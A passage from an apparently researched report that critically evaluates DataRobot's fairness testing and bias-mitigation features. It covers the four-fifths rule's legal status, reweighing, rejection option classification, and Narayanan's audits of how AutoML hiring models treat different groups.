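This overstates the four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) and three other federal bodies. Under the Guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, but there are exceptions in both directions. If a firm hires four of five men and three of five women, the ratio is 0.75, but the agencies may disregard the difference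 because hiring one more woman would have made the rates equal. If it hires 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, but the agencies may still act because the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Even real adverse impact does not prove that an employer broke the law. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the test under Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination. The person complaining must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the person complaining can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. A fairness value does not help establish either the employer's defense or the refusal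 of an alternative.

In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) trace the rule to California in 1972, where 80% seems to have been a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. They quote official guidance that describes it as a "rule of thumb" and "not intended as a legal definition", and note that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. DataRobot compares each group with the one that has the highest rate, as the Guidelines do, and so avoids the mistake they criticize in a common version of the metric, which uses the majority group for comparison.

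The Guidelines may soon be rescinded. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they were unconstitutional because they press employers to make decisions based on race. The Office of Personnel Management has since removed references to them from its own hiring regulations. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to issue a final rule rescinding them in November 2026, effective in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. None of this changes Title VII, and individuals and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, so employers still have a legal reason to measure the gap.

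DataRobot also applies 0.8 beyond the rule's scope. The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group and specifically exclude age discrimination, but DataRobot uses age brackets as one of its two examples of a protected feature. Its default is 0.8 for all eight metrics, although the rule concerns only selection rates. Watkins and Chen, whose survey did not include DataRobot, found the same practice in Aequitas, another fairness toolkit.

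A fairness threshold of 0.8 can be very lenient when applied to an error metric. A model that identifies 95% of the men a company hired and 77% of the women gets a fairness value of 0.81 and passes, even though it misses women more than four times as often. The threshold is a reasonable starting point for comparing hiring rates, but users who keep it for anything else should be able to explain why.

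### Tracing bias and monitoring it

When a model is flagged for favoring one group, DataRobot's Cross-Class Data Disparity tool helps users look for the cause in the data. It plots every feature by how much its values differ between two groups and how important it is to the model. A feature that scores high on both may be a cause of the bias. In DataRobot's hiring example, that feature is the number of internships. Applicants under 40 tend to have more than two, those aged 40 and over tend to have two or fewer, and the model relies heavily on the number. This probably disadvantages people who started their careers before internships were common.

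DataRobot's *Bias and fairness* says the tool depicts "why a model is biased", which is too strong because the plot shows a difference between groups and a feature that matters, but not how much of the gap that feature causes. Dropping internships might change little if the model can recover much of the same information from graduation year. Retraining without the feature and running the fairness test again would show how much the gap changes.

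Bias can also appear after a model goes into use. DataRobot describes a hiring model that started out fair but fell below the fairness threshold for women within a few weeks. Its drift charts showed that new applicants had more education than the people in the training data, a possible reason for the change.

Proportional and equal parity need only the predictions, so the software can calculate them as soon as applicants arrive. The four error metrics also need actual outcomes, so DataRobot's *Set up fairness monitoring* requires an association ID for them, which lets the software match each prediction with its later outcome. *Set up fairness monitoring* does not list prediction balance among the metrics that need an ID, although the reference page defines that metric using actual outcomes too.

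A lender that always follows the model's advice can upload outcomes only for people the model approved. The true favorable rate among them is 100% for every group, so the model passes a comparison of those rates however unfair it is. The favorable predictive value would still be informative, because it concerns only approved applicants.

By default, DataRobot labels a deployment "At Risk" when more than one protected feature is below the threshold, and "Failing" when more than two are. If that rule is taken literally, a model that fails badly only on gender would trigger neither label. Elsewhere, the same page describes the setting as a count of protected classes, so an owner should test the alert before relying on it.

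### Reweighing the training data

According to DataRobot's guide, a company can reduce bias before, during or after training. The software offers one method for use before training and another for use afterwards.

Reweighing happens before training. It gives some rows more influence than others, so that the favorable outcome is no more common in one group than another. DataRobot describes the weights only in general terms, but the standard formula comes from Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders (2012):

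weight = (rows in the group × rows with the outcome) ÷ (all rows × rows with both)

If the 100 applicants were training data, the weights would be as follows.

| | Actual number | Weight | Weighted number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men hired | 60 | 0.93 | 56 |
| Men rejected | 10 | 1.40 | 14 |
| Women hired | 20 | 1.20 | 24 |
| Women rejected | 10 | 0.60 | 6 |

In the weighted data, the company hired 80% of men and 80% of women. A model trained on this data is therefore less likely to use being a woman, or anything associated with it, to predict rejection. Its predictions for men and women can still differ, since other features may differ between the groups. DataRobot says reweighing mainly improves proportional parity. Reweighing requires an algorithm that can use weights, which rules out several, including k-nearest neighbors and naive Bayes.

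### Changing decisions near the cutoff

The second method, rejection option-based classification, leaves the trained model unchanged but alters some of its decisions on predictions close to the cutoff, the same uncertain cases that a humility rule would flag. Within a band around the cutoff, the standard version gives members of the disadvantaged group the favorable outcome and members of the advantaged group the unfavorable one. If women are the disadvantaged group in a hiring model with a cutoff of 0.5 and a band from 0.4 to 0.6, a woman who scores 0.45 is hired and a man who scores 0.55 is rejected.

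Suppose the band contains eight women just below the cutoff and five men just above it. After the change, the model would predict hiring 18 of 30 women and 50 of 70 men, and the women's fairness value would double from 0.42 to 0.84. The argument for the method is that the model's predictions for these 13 people were close to guesses, so reversing them reduces accuracy only slightly. But if the company had actually hired only three of the eight women, the women's favorable predictive value would drop from 0.80 to 0.61, and the model would fail a test that it used to pass.

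The band also has to contain enough people. In DataRobot's example for class balance, women score between 0.2 and 0.4 and men between 0.7 and 0.9, so a band from 0.4 to 0.6 would contain almost nobody.

DataRobot demonstrated the method on a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Women's fairness value on the chosen metric improved from 0.21 to 0.89. But if fewer women than men in the data earned that much, the new predictions are less accurate, even though they are more equal. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the predictions are for.

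The Bias vs Accuracy chart plots each model's accuracy against its fairness, so users can see how bias mitigation affects accuracy. DataRobot says mitigation typically lowers accuracy slightly, although the mitigated model in its example is both more accurate and fairer than the original.

In hiring, the method also carries a legal risk. In the standard version, the man at 0.55 loses the job because he is a man, even if the user keeps the protected feature out of the model's training, as DataRobot suggests where the law forbids using it as an input. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests, or altering the results, on the basis of race or sex. A court might well treat a hiring model as such a test. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral-looking change amounts to intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter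 the racial balance, a view that would make reweighing suspect too.

### What mitigation can't be used on

Mitigation handles one protected feature at a time, and the software will not mitigate a model twice. An employer that corrects for gender can't then correct the same model for race, and the first correction could make the racial gap worse. The tests also check each feature separately, so they can miss a model that treats Black women badly but treats women and Black applicants acceptably on average. Combining race and gender into a single column would avoid this, but the groups would be much smaller, and the rejection option method needs at least two groups with 100 training rows each.

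DataRobot also excludes blended models, which combine the predictions of several other models, and any project that splits its data by time. The second exclusion could matter a lot to lenders, who have good reason to train on older loans and test on newer ones.

Projects run with SHAP support are also ineligible for bias mitigation. These instructions cover DataRobot Classic, where a customer could use XEMP instead of SHAP. In the newer interface, a customer may have to choose between explaining a model's predictions and mitigating its bias.

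## What outside reviewers found

Two analysts at research firms commented on DataRobot's fairness tests when the tests came out in December 2020. In TechTarget's *DataRobot releases new feature to detect AI bias*, Ritu Jyoti of IDC called them useful to customers and argued that companies could make more money by reducing bias. Mike Gualtieri of Forrester gave his highest praise to a competitor, IBM's Watson OpenScale, which was already two years old. Amazon had released its own bias tool earlier in December.

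These comments are mostly of historical interest. Neither analyst described testing DataRobot's software, and Gualtieri may not have seen it, since the remark TechTarget quotes concerns only IBM's software. The comments do show that DataRobot was entering a market where much larger companies already had similar tools.

In *The Technological Emergence of AutoML*, Scriven, Kedziora and colleagues (2022) surveyed AutoML products like DataRobot's and their use in industry. They found too few academic case studies to support broad claims about how the products perform in real businesses. They advised skepticism toward commercial products, especially those with confidential source code, because promotional material is biased. They also argued that accuracy and training speed are not enough to judge such software by, since a business may also need a model it can explain or a way to reduce bias.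 Approving loans, for example, calls for more thought about bias than predicting machinery faults.

### A study that found no fairness tests

Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan, a doctoral researcher at the University of Bordeaux, has evaluated DataRobot's fairness features twice, with very different results. The first evaluation, *Democratise with Care* (Narayanan, 2023), covered four products: DataRobot, Dataiku, H2O Studio and RapidMiner Studio. Narayanan used data on a Portuguese bank's customers to train models that predict credit default, and noted what each product offered. Dataiku could evaluate a finished model on four fairness metrics. The other three, including DataRobot, had no such feature, and none of the four could take fairness into account when building a model.

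This is hard to reconcile with DataRobot's documentation, because the company had released fairness tests in 2020 and mitigation in 2022. Narayanan may have used an edition without these features, but the paper names no edition or version. It also describes all four products as open-source software that Narayanan downloaded and installed, which is odd because DataRobot is a commercial product that runs in the cloud.

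Alternatively, the tests may have been there and Narayanan missed them. Users have to choose a protected feature before DataRobot can compare groups, so someone who uploads a table, trains some models and looks at the results could easily finish without seeing a fairness score. In that case, the study is poor evidence of what DataRobot can do but fairly good evidence of what a newcomer would notice. Narayanan was worried about newcomers, who are the least likely to look for an unfamiliar setting.

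### An audit of 80 features

Two years later, in the doctoral thesis *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) audited eight AutoML tools for use in hiring: the same four products and four code libraries, which users control by writing Python. DataRobot came first, with 85% of the fairness-related features on Narayanan's list. Dataiku had 70%, RapidMiner 23%, H2O Studio 19%, and each of the libraries 5%. The method now included reading the official tutorials and documentation, which may be why the result changed so much.

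| Part of the audit | Example of what it covers | DataRobot | Dataiku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts and user development | Training users and telling them what the tool is unsuitable for | 89% | 67% |
| Interface and experience | Alerts and visible model decisions | 83% | 67% |
| Information architecture | Clear menus, labels and charts | 93% | 80% |
| Human augmentation | Letting people question and override results | 85% | 75% |
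| Care and responsibility | Guardrails, accountability and incident reports | 78% | 61% |

These percentages fit a list of 80 features, of which DataRobot had 68 and Dataiku 56. The thesis's overall percentages are wrong, however. Across the eight tools, Narayanan counts 173 features as present, 211 as partial and 256 as missing, and gives the shares as 29%, 35% and 36%. The counts add up to 640, so the shares should be 27%, 33% and 40%. This error does not affect DataRobot's score, because the eight tools' individual scores add up to 173 features.

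More importantly, the score gives every feature equal weight, so a clear menu counts as much as a warning about a biased model. The ratings are also one author's judgments. No outside users took part, so the conclusions about non-experts rest on Narayanan's simulations of how they would work. Some of the judgments conflict. Narayanan credits DataRobot with charts that show bias for each group, but also writes that none of the tools lets users visually compare performance across demographic groups.

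Even so, the audit is reasonable evidence that DataRobot offers more help with fairness than most of its competitors. A few doubtful ratings can't explain the gap between 85% and 23%. DataRobot's lead over Dataiku is less secure because it is only 12 features.

### How the models treated different groups

Narayanan also tested the models that the tools produced, and here DataRobot did much worse. H2O Studio failed to create a model, but the other seven tools each trained models on six sets of employment data. Narayanan compared the results across groups with Fairlearn, an open-source Python library.

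The comparison depends on two rates. The true positive rate, which DataRobot calls the true favorable rate, is the share of qualified people whom the model selects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it selects. "Qualified" means that the employer hired them or, in some datasets, that they won promotion, were satisfied or left the company. The equalized-odds gap adds the difference between groups on the first rate to the difference on the second. In the thesis's example, a model selects 78% of qualified men and 57% of qualified women, along with 26% of unqualified men and 14% of unqualified women. The differences are 0.21 and 0.12, so the gap is 0.33. A gap of 0 is ideal, and the maximum is 2 because the measure adds two differences that can each be as large as 1.

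DataRobot's results were as follows.

| Dataset | Rows | Groups compared | True positive gap | Equalized-odds gap | Narayanan's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring (simulated) | 1,204 | Gender | 0.280 | 0.442 | Highly biased |
| Campus placement | 215 | Gender | 0.043 | 0.150 | Fair |
| Promotion | 54,808 | Gender | 0.027 | 0.027 | Fair |
| Job satisfaction (fictional) | 500 | City and suburb | 0.107 | 0.160 | Partially biased |
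| IBM attrition (fictional) | 1,470 | Gender | 0.029 | 0.046 | Fair |
| Utrecht recruitment | 4,000 | Gender | 0.823 | 0.948 | Highly biased |

The Utrecht gap of 0.948 was the largest for any tool on any dataset. The next worst tool on the same data, the H2O library, had a gap of 0.479. DataRobot's model selected no qualified applicants in the gender category "Other" and about 82% of qualified men, the highest rate of any group, which gives a true positive gap of 0.823. On the simulated hiring data, the model was biased against men, selecting roughly 70% of qualified women and 40% of qualified men. DataRobot therefore does not seem to favor one gender consistently, because the bias depends on the data and the resulting model.

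Having many fairness features did not lead to fair models. AutoGluon, a code library with 4 of the 80 features, was rated "fair" on five datasets and "partially biased" on the sixth, while DataRobot, with 68 of the features, was rated "fair" on three.

This probably happened because the test never used DataRobot's fairness features. Narayanan lists four steps: create an account, upload the data, run the automated modeling and calculate the metrics in Fairlearn. None of them marks gender as a protected feature or turns on mitigation. If a user had marked gender and chosen true favorable rate parity, "Other" would have had a fairness value of 0, below the threshold of 0.8. If the group was very small, the software should at least have warned that it had too little data.

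Narayanan criticizes DataRobot for producing the Utrecht model without any warning. That is a fair criticism of the default settings, which an inexperienced HR department would probably leave unchanged. But a more careful customer would want to know how well the fairness tests or the mitigation methods work once someone turns them on, and the result can't show that.

### How far to trust the figures

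The thesis's summary of the Utrecht data does not give the size of the "Other" group, which affects how much the result means. If the model had an even chance of selecting each qualified person in the group and there were only three, it would miss all three one time in eight. If there were 30, it would be extremely unlikely to miss them all by chance. Other tools did select qualified people from this group, and Dataiku's model selected about 86% of them. The data therefore contained enough information for a model to identify qualified people in the group, but a few people could still account for much of the difference between the tools.

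One column of the Utrecht results also looks wrong. Besides the true positive gap, Narayanan reports a gap in precision, the share of people the model selected who were qualified. For five of the seven tools, including DataRobot, the two gaps are almost identical. They measure different things and would rarely match so closely, so one may be an accidental copy of the other. The claim that DataRobot's model excluded "Other" does not depend on the precision column, but the coincidence is a reason to repeat the test.

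A more basic problem with the campus placement data is that the salary column reveals the outcome, which is whether a student got a job. Salary is blank for 31.16% of students, exactly the share who were not placed. A model can therefore use the blanks to identify those students, which is the target leakage that DataRobot itself lists as a failure of trust. Three of the code libraries and Dataiku made no errors on this dataset. Narayanan suspects overfitting, where a model memorizes its training data, but leakage is a simpler explanation. DataRobot's model did make errors, which could mean that it did not use the salary column. Either way, a verdict of "fair" on these data is weak evidence of how a tool would treat real applicants.

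A model can be fair and still perform poorly. In the promotion data, the employer promoted only about 8.5% of staff, and DataRobot's model identified roughly a third of those promoted, among both men and women. It was judged fair because it missed both groups at about the same rate. On the simulated hiring data, FLAML, another of the libraries, selected hardly anyone, which Narayanan describes as technically fair because it treats everyone poorly.

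Another of the thesis's measures, the difference between the shares of each group that a model selects, works poorly when selection rates are low. Narayanan counts a difference of up to 0.10 as fair. If a model promotes 4% of men and 1% of women, the difference is 0.03, so the model passes even though a man is four times as likely to be promoted. DataRobot's approach is clearly better for rare outcomes like promotion because it divides one rate by the other. Women would get a fairness value of 0.25, and the software would flag them.

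### Can a packaged tool judge fairness?

Lewicki, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out of Context* that fairness depends on where and how people use a model, while companies that sell AI as a service want one product to suit as many customers as possible. Even if a fairness test works perfectly, a model that seems fair in one setting may be misleading or harmful in another. The vendor cannot foresee every use, and the customer, who knows the setting, may lack the expertise or access to check the model.

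In the Utrecht data, the companies accepted men more often than other applicants, and rugby players more often than people who played other sports or none. A fairness test can measure the difference between men and women, but it can't determine whether rugby is relevant to the job or mostly a sign that the applicant is a man. The equalized-odds gap also can't show whether the companies' past decisions were sound, because it is calculated on the assumption that those decisions were correct, as are DataRobot's own error metrics.

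DataRobot can reply that it leaves these judgments to the customer and presents its recommended metric only as a guide. The reply has some merit. Lewicki and colleagues sort AI services into three types by how much control customers have, and AutoML platforms give them the most. Unlike a company that buys a finished face-recognition service, a DataRobot customer supplies the training data and can retrain the model.

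But control only helps customers who know how to use it, and AutoML vendors sell largely to people who don't build models for a living. Lewicki and colleagues cite earlier research that found large mismatches between fairness toolkits and what practitioners need from them. They also note that the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, would place most duties on the "provider" of an AI system, which may sometimes be the customer. An employer that built a hiring model with rented software could then be legally responsible for bias it didn't know how to look for.

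Software could do more to prompt such a customer without deciding what is fair. RapidMiner identifies columns such as gender and age as sensitive, according to Narayanan. If DataRobot similarly asked users whether to compare results by gender before deploying a model, it might well have caught the Utrecht result. A prompt would not be enough on its own, because even though RapidMiner identifies sensitive columns, its model for the promotion data picked out 29% of the women who deserved promotion and 13% of the men who did.
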